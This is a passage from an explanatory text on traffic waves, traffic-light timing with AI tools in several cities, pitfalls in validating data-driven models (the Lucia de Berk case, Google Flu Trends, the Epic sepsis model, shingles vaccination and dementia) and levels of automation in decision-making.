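| 133.3 | 0 | 0 |

The critical density in this model is about 20 cars per kilometre. Letting more cars onto the road beyond that density reduces the number that get through, which is why some motorways have traffic lights on their entrance ramps. The table also shows that a controller needs speeds as well as counts, because a detector that counts 860 cars an hour could be under a crawling jam or an almost empty road.

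### Jams that no driver can see whole

Dense traffic is also unstable. When one driver brakes slightly, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and this repeats down the line until a driver stops. Cars then leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam moves backwards along the road even though every car moves forwards. In the model above, each driver starts 1.5 seconds after the one in front and 7.5 metres further back, so the front of the jam moves backwards at 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h.

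In what engineers call a stop-and-go wave, a driver sees brake lights, stops, and then finds an open road with no accident. The wave becomes visible only when someone plots the positions of many cars against time, which makes it an emergent pattern.

In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan published an experiment showing that such waves need no outside cause. They put about 20 drivers on a circular track and asked them to drive at a constant speed, according to Transport Topics' *Experiment Shows AI in Connected Cars Eased Rush Hour Congestion*. The track had no junctions, bottlenecks or lane changes, but waves formed anyway.

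Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment on a 260-metre ring with 21 or 22 cars, one of which could control its own speed. They told the other drivers to close any gap that opened, so that nobody would smooth out the wave on purpose. Once a wave had formed, the controlled car began driving at roughly the average speed of the traffic. The gap in front of it grew when the car ahead sped up and shrank when that car braked, so the drivers behind had much less reason to brake.

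The researchers tried this once with software holding a speed they had chosen, once with a trained human driver doing the same, and once with software that calculated the average speed itself. The table compares the first period with waves to the best period under control.

| Controlled by | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, chosen speed | −80.8% | −42.5% | +14.1% |
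| Trained driver | −49.5% | −22.1% | +9.8% |
| Software, own estimate | −54.7% | −28.1% | −2.5% |

The evidence for smoother driving is good, since in the first two runs the wave came back when control ended. In the first run it also partly returned when the researchers set the car's speed slightly above the average. The evidence for extra flow is much weaker. Flow fell slightly in one run, and in the run with the biggest gain, the highest flow, 2,133 cars an hour, came after the researchers switched the controller off. Choosing the best period also makes all of these figures look better than they should.

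On a motorway, unlike a single-lane ring, other drivers can change lanes into any gap. In November 2022 a group of universities and companies called CIRCLES therefore put 100 specially equipped cars into rush-hour traffic on Nashville's Interstate 24, which carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. The project report, *CIRCLES*, estimates that these cars made up at least about 2% of the traffic around them. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes the control system, in which a central computer used live traffic data to send each car a target speed, and software in the car adjusted the cruise control using the car's own sensors.

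The most detailed published result concerns one of these cars in one wave. Hayat and colleagues found that the variance of speed among vehicles up to 400 metres behind the car was 52% lower than among those up to 1,400 metres ahead of it. The typical deviation from the average speed was about 16 km/h ahead of the car and 11 km/h behind it. The benefit faded after about 600 metres, and over the full 1,400 metres behind the car, the variance was 5% higher than ahead of it. The wave travelled through the whole stretch in a lane without a controlled car, which makes it less likely that the wave was dying out anyway. This result shows that the method can work on a real motorway, but a single car in a single wave is too little evidence to tell how well it usually works.

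Some of the other cars used controllers that software had developed by trial and error in simulation (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*). In a comparison of earlier studies, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) lists a 12–16% cut in carbon dioxide for the field data from that work. This figure comes from the project's emissions model rather than from measured exhaust.

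Ji and colleagues also estimated how much smoother driving could cut emissions in total. They took nine weeks of rush-hour data from the Nashville cameras and calculated a smoother version of each journey, with the same distance and travel time. The smoothed car could never be ahead of the real one or more than a tenth of a mile (160 metres) behind it. Smoothing cut the estimated carbon dioxide from passenger cars by 9.8–14.1%, depending on the lane, and lorries had roughly twice the potential. These figures are closer to upper limits than forecasts, because the calculation uses the whole journey in advance, while on a real road the traffic ahead can only be predicted.

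They also point out that waves in the ring experiments were about ten times as closely spaced as on real motorways. Absorbing a real wave can take a gap of up to 320 metres, and in earlier field tests other drivers cut into large gaps or tailgated the car leaving one. The 42.5% fuel saving on the ring is therefore a poor guide to savings on real motorways.

### How engineers time traffic lights

A badly timed light is easier to correct than a wave, because it causes the same delay many times a day. Three settings matter most. The cycle is the time a light takes to serve every direction once. The green share, or split, is the part of the cycle that each direction gets. The offset is the delay between the start of green at one junction and at the next.

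Small errors in a direction's share of green time add up. If 12 cars arrive in each 90-second cycle and each needs 2 seconds to get through, that direction needs 24 seconds of green. With only 20 seconds, two cars are left over each cycle, and after half an hour the queue is 40 cars longer.

The offset should match the time it takes to drive between the junctions. For junctions 400 metres apart and cars travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, it is

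400 / 13.9 ≈ 29 seconds

Suppose both lights have a 90-second cycle with 45 seconds of green. If they turn green together, cars from the first junction start reaching the second 29 seconds later, when 16 seconds of green are left. Only cars that leave in the first 16 seconds get through, and about 64% have to stop. An offset of 29 seconds lets all of them through.

With that offset, however, about 71% of the cars coming the other way have to stop, compared with 64% when the lights turn green together. Both directions could have a clear run only if the cycle were 58 seconds, twice the driving time, and that may be too short for a busy junction with pedestrian crossings. Cars already queuing at the second light also need time to move off before others arrive, so the best offset may be less than 29 seconds. With six unevenly spaced junctions, the best settings are hard to find by eye.

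Many traffic lights run on fixed schedules based on old manual traffic counts. Others use detectors to extend or skip a green light, and adaptive systems continually adjust signal timing across several junctions together. In Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, the traffic engineer Aleksandar Stevanovic estimates that only 4–5% of US signals are adaptive. Wang and colleagues report that authorities usually wait three to five years before retiming fixed-schedule lights that have no detectors.

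### Finding a badly timed light without new sensors

Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan, General Motors and the county road commission looked for badly timed traffic lights in Birmingham, Michigan, using only tracks from General Motors cars. On one approach to a junction, they estimated that about 6% of vehicles were sending data. If ten cars arrive there per cycle, on average fewer than one is tracked, so a single cycle provides almost no information.

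Because a fixed-time light repeats itself exactly, the researchers could overlay tracks from different cycles. They took all the tracks from 10 am to 3 pm on weekdays over three weeks and shifted each by a whole number of cycles to line them up in a single cycle. With a 90-second cycle, this combines 3,000 cycles. At ten arrivals per cycle, the combined data would contain about 1,800 tracked cars, enough to show when cars usually arrive, how far from the light they stop and when they leave. If most of them arrive just after the light turns red, the offset is probably wrong.

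To predict the effect of new timings, the researchers also needed the total amount of traffic, which the tracks don't show directly. They estimated it by trying different values for the share of cars that were tracked. A lower share implies more cars on the road, and so longer queues and delays. They chose the share at which the delay their queueing model predicted matched the delay in the tracks, then ran the model with different timings. On Adams Road, it predicted that adding 36 seconds to the offset between the first two junctions would reduce delay there by about 16% and stops by 27%.

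The city changed offsets on two of its three main roads in March 2022. The researchers compared three weeks of weekday tracks before the change with three weeks after it:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams Road, delay per junction | 13.89 s | 12.19 s | −12.2% |
| Adams Road, stops per junction | 0.44 | 0.36 | −18.5% |
| Old Woodward Avenue, delay per junction | 18.29 s | 17.60 s | −3.8% |
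| Old Woodward Avenue, stops per junction | 0.49 | 0.44 | −10.8% |

The paper's summary reports reductions of up to 20% in delay and 30% in stops, which are closer to the results for Adams Road in the morning peak. At midday on Old Woodward Avenue, delay rose by 0.9%. The study did not compare these roads with an unchanged one, so a difference in traffic between March and April could account for some of the changes, especially the smaller ones. Even so, the method found real faults at junctions, most of which had no detectors.

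Google's Green Light works in a similar way with tracks from Google Maps. Software infers how a light is timed from where cars slow down and stop, then suggests changes such as moving a few seconds of green from one direction to another. City engineers decide whether to make each change. According to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded*, the service is running in 18 cities and, based on early numbers, could cut stops by up to 30% and emissions at junctions by up to 10%.

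### Results from cities

Boston has retimed 114 junctions based on Green Light's recommendations. City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that newly retimed junctions had an average of 13.5% less delay and 20% fewer stops, while one of the best-performing junctions had 24% less delay and 34% fewer stops. The city had the traffic data company INRIX evaluate the changes, so these results don't depend on Google's assessment. For an authority deciding whether to join, the averages are a better basis for planning than the results from the best junctions.

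The town of San Anselmo, California, installed a different kind of system at one very busy junction in August 2025. It tracks cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, simulates the next few moments up to ten times a second, and chooses among signal timings that engineers have allowed. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports that drivers spent about 30% less time in traffic there, saving 91 hours altogether. It is hard to judge what this result means for other towns without knowing the period over which drivers saved those hours or how the signals were timed before.

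Beijing has AI-controlled traffic lights at 19 junctions in its Haidian district, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). The system can extend a green light by 1 to 15 seconds when a junction is congested. At 13 of the junctions, all in one neighbourhood, speeds were reportedly about 21% higher and the congestion index 19% lower. The newspaper doesn't say who evaluated the results, and it describes conventional lights as keeping the same timing 24 hours a day, a baseline that would be easy to improve on.

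Shanghai's deployment is far larger. Xinhua's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026) reports that average speed rose by 4.1% at more than 1,200 junctions, 14.3% on 15 key roads and 12% in five central areas. The 4.1% gain may be the most useful figure for another big city, since authorities tend to start with the places that have the most room for improvement. But the gains on key roads and in central areas may also be larger because coordinating a whole road achieves more than adjusting junctions one at a time.

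One of the Shanghai cases shows why it matters to find the cause of a jam. Traffic near Changhai Hospital was backing up because the hospital's car park was full and cars were queuing in the road. The authority coordinated 20 junctions in the surrounding area, and navigation data showed average speed rising by 13.2% and flow by 14.9%. Density, which is flow divided by speed, therefore rose by only about 1.5%, so the streets held almost the same number of cars at any moment, but the cars passed through faster. Some of the extra traffic may have come from neighbouring streets, in which case the benefit to the whole city also depends on what happened there.

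### Why the gains can look larger than they are

Henry Liu, one of the engineers behind the Birmingham trial, doesn't put much weight on the percentages from his own system or Google's. "It's all dependent on the baseline you're comparing to," he told Scientific American. More than three quarters of Birmingham's lights hadn't been retimed in over two years, so a competent engineer with a fresh traffic count might also have produced a large improvement. Most of the 70 junctions in Google's early results didn't have adaptive lights either.

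This criticism seems right to me as applied to the headline figures, but it leaves the main advantage of vehicle tracks intact.

Because the data already exist, an authority could retime its lights every few weeks instead of every few years, before the settings go out of date. A city would have to compare the software's timings with those from conventional retiming by engineers to find out whether they are also better. Boston is well placed to do this because it carried out 81 conventional retimings in a single fiscal year.

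The results also depend on whom the evaluators count. The Boston, Beijing and Shanghai evaluations give speeds, delays or stops for vehicles, without separate figures for pedestrians or bus passengers. The Birmingham researchers left out side streets, which is fairly reasonable because they had changed only the offsets and not anyone's share of green time. When a change moves green time from one group to another, leaving people out can reverse the result. Suppose a new timing saves 2 seconds for each of 900 cars an hour, carrying 1.2 people on average, for a total of 2,160 person-seconds. If it also delays 12 buses with 40 people on each by 10 seconds, and 300 pedestrians by 5 seconds, they lose 6,300 person-seconds, so travelers lose time overall even though car delays fall.

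Scientific American reports that Google avoided much of this problem by choosing test junctions without bus lanes, cycle lanes, trams or busy pedestrian crossings. This makes the results a weaker guide to city centres. In Manchester, engineers often ignored Green Light's suggestions because they had deliberately timed the lights to favour buses or keep commuters out of residential streets. Seattle reversed one recommended change after finding no net benefit.

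Claims about emissions need the most caution. Scientific American cites a US Congressional Budget Office estimate that congestion causes only about 2% of the country's transport emissions, so even a large cut in idling at junctions would reduce the total only slightly. Faster roads can also attract drivers from other routes and encourage longer commutes, and adding a road can slow everyone down, which is known as Braess's paradox. An evaluation that measures only the retimed junctions for three weeks would miss most of these effects.

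## Checking that a pattern is real and holds elsewhere

A search through millions of records finds many patterns that are useless or misleading. Some occur by chance, while others are in the data only because of the way it was collected, or hold in one hospital but not in the next. A hospital or traffic authority can catch most of these before anyone acts on them. In most of the cases below, people skipped a check or did it too late.

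### Chance

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 harmless drugs for a link with heart attacks at the usual 5% significance level. About 50 will show a link by chance. If the regulator also tests 20 harmful drugs, in studies large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting each one, about 16 of those will show a link too. Only about 24% of the 66 links found will be real.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each drug has to pass at the 0.005% level. This reduces the chance of even one false signal among the 1,000 harmless drugs to about 5%, but the same studies would then detect only about two of the 20 harmful drugs.

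Retesting the 66 signals on new data works better here. About 13 harmful drugs and two or three harmless ones would pass a second test at the 5% level, so roughly five in six of the remaining signals would be real. Retesting on the original records would not help, because all 66 would pass again.

### Lucia de Berk

In 2003 a Dutch court convicted Lucia de Berk, a children's nurse, of four murders and three attempted murders. After an appeal in 2004, the number of murder convictions rose to seven. According to *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), colleagues had suspected her for months because of gossip about her childhood and personality. Nobody had seen her harm a patient. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) gives the figures that Henk Elffers, a law psychologist, used as the court's statistical adviser.

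| Ward | All shifts | Her shifts | All incidents | Incidents on her shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 |

Elffers assumed that an incident was equally likely on every shift, whoever was on duty, and that incidents were independent of each other. On those assumptions, the chance that all eight incidents at the children's hospital would fall on her shifts is

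(142/1,029) × (141/1,028) × … × (135/1,022) ≈ 1 in 9 million

Elffers multiplied this by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because a run like this could have happened to any of them. That gave about 1 in 335,000. The corresponding chances for the other two wards were about 1 in 73 and 1 in 14. He multiplied the three and told the court that the probability was 1 in 342 million.

Each of the three numbers is a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing unusual is going on. Multiplying p-values doesn't produce another p-value. If a nurse had average results on 20 wards, with a p-value of 0.5 on each, the product would be about one in a million. As Gill and colleagues point out, this makes a nurse more likely to be accused simply for having worked in several hospitals.

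Correcting that mistake would not have helped de Berk much. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, gives about 1 in 1.6 million for the same three numbers. The assumption that nurses are interchangeable matters far more. A nurse decides when to call a doctor, and without that call there is usually no "incident" to record. Nurses also work different mixes of day, night and weekend shifts, and patients are more likely to deteriorate at some hours than at others.

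Gill and colleagues therefore let the rate of incidents vary from nurse to nurse. With 201 shifts, an innocent nurse would expect 201 × 27/1,734, or 3.13, incidents. If rates follow an exponential distribution, the chance of 14 or more is

(3.13 / 4.13)¹⁴ ≈ 0.021

or about 1 in 49. The exponential distribution implies a lot of variation, since in two out of three pairs of nurses one would have at least twice the other's rate. Nobody had measured whether real nurses differ that much, so 1 in 49 is not a firm estimate either. But it does show that the tiny probability depended on an assumption nobody had tested. A country with tens of thousands of nurses will have many to whom a 1-in-49 run happens.

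The data had more serious problems than the arithmetic. Investigators counted events on de Berk's shifts as incidents and discarded events on other people's, according to *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007). *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) describes how several medical experts classified an incident as suspicious explicitly because she had been there. The table therefore partly measured how much people already suspected her, and no formula can correct for that. For a fair count, reviewers would have had to classify every death and emergency on the wards over a longer period, without knowing who was on duty. The children's ward had more incidents two years earlier than in the period Elffers believed was unusual, but it had a different name then, which the hospital's director did not mention to investigators.

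The appeal court said it had set the statistics aside, but Gill and colleagues argue that the verdict still rested on an intuition that so many incidents could hardly be chance. The philosopher of science Ton Derksen and his sister Metta de Noo, a doctor, were the first to actively contest the case. They reviewed the medical records and found inconsistencies in how investigators had classified and timed several incidents. Other academics criticized the calculation, new medical evidence emerged, and a court acquitted de Berk at a retrial in 2010.

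### Stability over time

Patterns that stand out in one period often fade in the next. Suppose a city has 1,000 equally dangerous junctions that average two crashes a year each. By luck, about 17 of them will have six or more crashes this year. Next year those 17 will average about two each, whether or not the city has rebuilt them. An engineer who picks the worst junctions from a single year will therefore wrongly conclude that they are more dangerous than the rest, and will then see a large improvement after any change.

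Google Flu Trends failed on a much larger scale. Official US figures on flu-like illness arrived about two weeks late, and in 2008 Google tried to fill the gap by counting searches. Its engineers compared the weekly frequency of each of 50 million common search queries with the figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They combined the 45 best matches into one measure and fitted a straight line between the log odds of a flu-related search and the log odds of a doctor's visit for flu-like illness. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, reports that Flu Trends was initially 97% accurate against the CDC data.

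Google Flu Trends expanded to 29 countries. In early 2013 it overestimated the peak of the flu season by more than 140%, according to *Using web search queries to monitor influenza-like illness*. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) gives the best-known diagnosis of why Google's flu estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. One cause was overfitting, in which a model matches chance patterns in its training data. Google had compared 50 million queries with only 1,152 data points (a figure also given in *Modernizing the Methods and Analytics Curricula for Health Science Doctoral Programs*). Even if a test let through only one unrelated query in a million, about 50 would pass, which is more than the whole model used. Flu also comes in winter, so it matches searches for other winter topics,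 such as high school basketball, which the engineers had to remove.

Another cause was that people's searches changed. Google kept altering its search engine, for example by suggesting related health terms, and news coverage of flu led healthy people to search for it. *Does Twitter language reliably predict heart disease?* quotes a broader complaint from Lazer and colleagues that most celebrated big data are "not the output of instruments designed to produce valid and reliable data".

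*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* calls the service's reputation for failure "probably misplaced", because the most cited study of its errors followed an anomalous season in which they were much larger than before. That is a reasonable defence for average seasons, but public health officials need warnings most in anomalous ones. I think the more damaging result comes from a comparison by Lazer and colleagues, which Google could have run every season. They found that projecting the CDC's delayed figures forward gave better estimates than the search data did, and that combining the two worked better still.

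### Shortcuts

A model can also be right for a reason unrelated to the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. They trained a neural network on images from two of the systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-back images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from the third.

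The researchers then found that a network could identify, more than 99.9% of the time, which hospital system an X-ray came from. Possible clues include the type of machine and the metal markers that staff place beside the patient. Knowing the hospital system helps predict pneumonia because about 34% of the images from one system showed it, compared with about 1% from the other. Ranking the pooled images by hospital system alone gives an AUC of about 0.86 for pneumonia.

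Researchers can't say exactly how much of the 0.931 came from recognising hospitals. They can check whether the risk exists by training a model to predict the hospital from the same images, and by calculating accuracy within each hospital separately, where recognising the hospital doesn't help. Many developers do neither. As *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes, they often test X-ray algorithms on images from the same source as the training images, where this shortcut raises accuracy.

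### Treatment hidden in the data

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) revisits the project and explains that the rule matched the records. Doctors knew that pneumonia was dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did better than the average patient.

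Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die under ordinary care but only 5% die in intensive care, while 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. If every patient with asthma goes to intensive care, asthma will appear to halve the risk of death in the hospital's records. A hospital that used a model trained on those records to send patients with asthma home would quadruple their death rate.

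The researchers caught this problem because they could read the rule that the model had learned. More data would not have exposed it, and neither would testing at another hospital, since doctors there also send asthma patients to intensive care. The most accurate model, a neural network, had trained on the same data and might have learned the same rule without anyone being able to see it, so they decided not to use it on patients. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that shows how each factor affects the predicted risk as a graph. Asthma lowered the risk in that model too, and so did a history of heart disease, probably for the same reason. A doctor can spot such a graph in minutes and ask what happened to those patients after they arrived.

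### The wrong target

Developers choose which recorded quantity a model predicts. What people care about often isn't recorded, so developers use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. For example, an authority that wants to find dangerous crossings may use recorded crashes. A crossing so frightening that pedestrians avoid it will then look safe because few crashes happen there.

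*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses. To find the patients with the greatest need for care, the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. It did not use race as an input.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Among those whose scores were high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But at the same level of health, Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs a year, partly because they had less access to care. If the cut-off had selected equally sick patients from both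 groups, Black patients' share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This algorithm would have passed a conventional accuracy test, because the test would also have used cost as the right answer. The researchers found the fault by using a measure other than the label, the number of chronic conditions, to compare patients with the same score. When they and the manufacturer replaced cost with a label that combined cost and health, the gap in chronic conditions shrank by 84%.

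### New sites

External validation means testing a model on data from places or periods not used to build it. The best-known example in hospitals concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, so even a few hours' warning could be valuable. Epic, a US company that sells patient-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

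In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study, partly over how to define the outcome the model predicts. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which record the onset of sepsis imprecisely.

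In a later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model gave doctors new information. Doctors have often ordered blood tests or antibiotics by the time a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, and the model's inputs could include those orders. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays, and the patient developed sepsis in 4.9% of them. In 85% of those cases, signs of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria.

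| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, about 5% of alerts were correct, which is also the share of all patients who got sepsis, so an alert at that stage was no better than picking a patient at random. Much of the model's apparent accuracy seems to have come from doctors' suspicions, which reached it through their orders. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations, with different ways of working, had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes. That is possible, since a prompt can help even when someone already suspects sepsis, but better outcomes wouldn't show that the model gives early warning.

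### The current Epic model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For each system, they found the alert threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

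| Health system | AUC | Threshold (score out of 100) | Alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site and threshold. It also kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics or relevant tests. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it at a group of Massachusetts hospitals without showing doctors the scores. Its AUC was 0.89 but fell to 0.75, still well above 0.47, when they stopped counting predictions at the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

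The thresholds differ so much that one hospital can't safely copy another's. Michigan would catch far fewer cases with Emory's threshold of 37. The 60% also overstates the share of cases caught, because the model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria before then and were excluded from the study. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases.

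Its measured accuracy also depends on whether one counts patients or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. Taking each patient's highest score gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. This method makes the model look more accurate, because patients without sepsis typically left within hours and had little time to receive a high score. When the researchers instead checked, hour by hour, whether the model predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Both other studies found higher figures for individual predictions after local tuning, though they calculated them differently.

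Even the definition of onset may place it too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read accounts of real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the definition Epic used to train the second version of its model. Sepsis is easier to recognise in a written case than on a busy ward, but at Emory the model's typical warning came only 1.9 hours before the patient met that definition.

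A hospital still using the first version has good reason to replace it. A hospital considering the second version should first run it on its own patients with alerts off. None of the three studies of the second version tested whether it saves lives.

### Shingles vaccination and dementia

People who have had a shingles vaccine develop dementia less often, a recent finding that has passed more checks than most. The association alone proves little, because people who accept vaccines tend to look after their health in other ways. An ideal test would assign the vaccine at random, and Eyting, Xie and colleagues (2025) found conditions close to that in Wales, which they report in *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia*.

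When the Welsh programme began on 1 September 2013, people born on or after 2 September 1933 could have the vaccine for at least a year, while anyone born earlier could never have it. Only 0.01% of people born a week too early ever received it, compared with 47.2% of those born a week later. With only a week between their births, the two groups should otherwise be almost identical. Comparing them is called a natural experiment because an administrative rule divided people much as a random draw would.

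The researchers plotted the share of people with a new dementia diagnosis over seven years against their date of birth and looked for a jump at the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. Being eligible lowered the share by 1.3 percentage points. Since fewer than half of those eligible had the vaccine, the effect of actually having it must be larger:

1.3 / 0.472 ≈ 2.8 percentage points

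The published estimate, which uses a narrower range of birth dates, is 3.5 points, or a fifth of all new diagnoses. The 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 7.1 points, so the effect could be small.

The team then tested whether the result held up. They found no jump at the cut-off in earlier illnesses, flu vaccination, use of statins or education. Using the same method, they found that the vaccine reduced shingles by about as much as it had in clinical trials. They found no effect on most other common diseases, which a general difference in health would also have affected. They also found no effect when they moved the cut-off to other years. An analysis of death certificates from England and Wales found that eligibility for the vaccine prevented about 1 in 20 deaths from dementia over nine years.

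Similar age rules elsewhere allowed researchers to repeat the test. In Australia, Pomirchy, Bommer and colleagues found that eligibility for the vaccine lowered new dementia diagnoses by 1.8 percentage points over 7.4 years (*Herpes Zoster Vaccination and Dementia Occurrence*, 2025). *Herpes zoster vaccination and incident dementia in Canada* (2026) reports a reduction of 2.0 percentage points over 5.5 years in Ontario. *The effect of shingles vaccination at different stages of the dementia disease* reports that the vaccine also reduced diagnoses of mild cognitive impairment, but this is weaker confirmation because the study relies on the same Welsh cut-off.

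In Australia, eligibility raised recorded vaccination by only 16.4 percentage points, so the same division gives a reduction of 11 points among those vaccinated, about three times the Welsh figure. Unless the records missed many vaccinations, chance probably inflated the Australian estimate.

A newer analysis of English hospital data conflicts with the Welsh result. Prasad, in *The Shingles vaccine DOES NOT reduce dementia in England*, points out that shingles fell by 0.12 percentage points at the cut-off while dementia didn't fall. Munro, in *The truth about the shingles vaccine and dementia*, calls the analysis the largest and most robust replication so far. He rejects the objection that hospital records miss too many cases, because the Welsh result holds when researchers use hospital data alone. He also notes that regression discontinuity involves many choices, such as how wide a range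 of birth dates to include, that can change the result.

Positive results in three countries make an effect plausible, but the English result is a strong reason to doubt that it is as large as a fifth. A randomised trial could settle the matter, and a researcher interviewed in CIDRAP's *Shingles vaccine may protect against dementia* calls one the natural next step. In the meantime, the vaccine is worth having because it prevents shingles.

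### The order in which to run the checks

It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks, especially those for faults that would let a bad model pass the later ones.

1. Ask what the label records, who recorded it and whether they already suspected the answer. This mostly takes conversations with the people who fill in the records.
2. Put every input in order of time and remove anything that staff recorded after they had begun to act. Ask doctors or engineers to explain any factor that seems to lower a risk when it should raise it.
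3. Count the comparisons, correct for them, and retest whatever remains on fresh data.
4. Test on a later period, against the simplest forecast available, such as last month's figure.
5. Try to predict the hospital, camera or detector from the inputs. If that works, measure accuracy within each site.
6. Run the model silently at the new site and choose the threshold there. Once people act on its alerts they change the outcomes, so this is the last clean test, although patients and practice can still drift after launch.
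7. If anyone plans to change a treatment or a road because the pattern looks like a cause, look for a natural experiment or run a trial.

The last step is unnecessary for a model used only to decide whom to examine first, because accurate predictions are enough for that purpose even if the cause is unknown. The step was necessary for the asthma model because the hospital would have used the model's predictions to decide who received care.

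## Dividing decisions between people and machines

Once a model has passed these checks, the hospital or traffic authority has to decide how much of each decision to give to software. Engineers call the possible arrangements levels of automation. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, but five are enough for hospitals and roads.

| Arrangement | What the software does | Example |
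|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows a fact or a risk | A map of current traffic speeds |
| Recommends | Proposes an action for a person to accept or reject | An email suggesting a heart scan |
| Sorts cases | Settles who looks at a case, and how soon | Sending only the riskiest X-rays to a second doctor |
| Acts unless stopped | Announces an action and carries it out if nobody objects | Lowering a motorway speed limit after 30 seconds |
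| Acts alone | Carries out the action without asking | An implanted defibrillator |

Sometimes a machine has to decide because a person would take too long. An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a deadly rhythm, and the patient could die before a doctor approved the shock. High stakes alone therefore don't require a person's approval, but they are a good reason for it when there is time to think, especially if the action is hard to reverse. Approval matters more for an operation, which can't be undone, than for a blood test, which wastes only a few minutes if it proves unnecessary.

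Who should decide also depends on who has the missing information. A nurse who knows that a patient has just climbed the stairs can explain a fast pulse that software would flag. Where such knowledge often changes the answer, software should inform or recommend rather than decide. If the person approving a decision sees only the numbers the software has already used, their approval may add little.

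Sorting can harm patients even though the software makes no diagnosis, because a patient it wrongly puts at the back of the queue may wait for hours before anyone notices. An action that goes ahead unless somebody stops it depends on somebody watching. If the controller is busy with a crash and 30 seconds pass, the software has in effect acted alone. That is acceptable for lowering a speed limit but would be a bad way to open a closed lane where a broken-down car might be standing.

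### Two ways to run a traffic light

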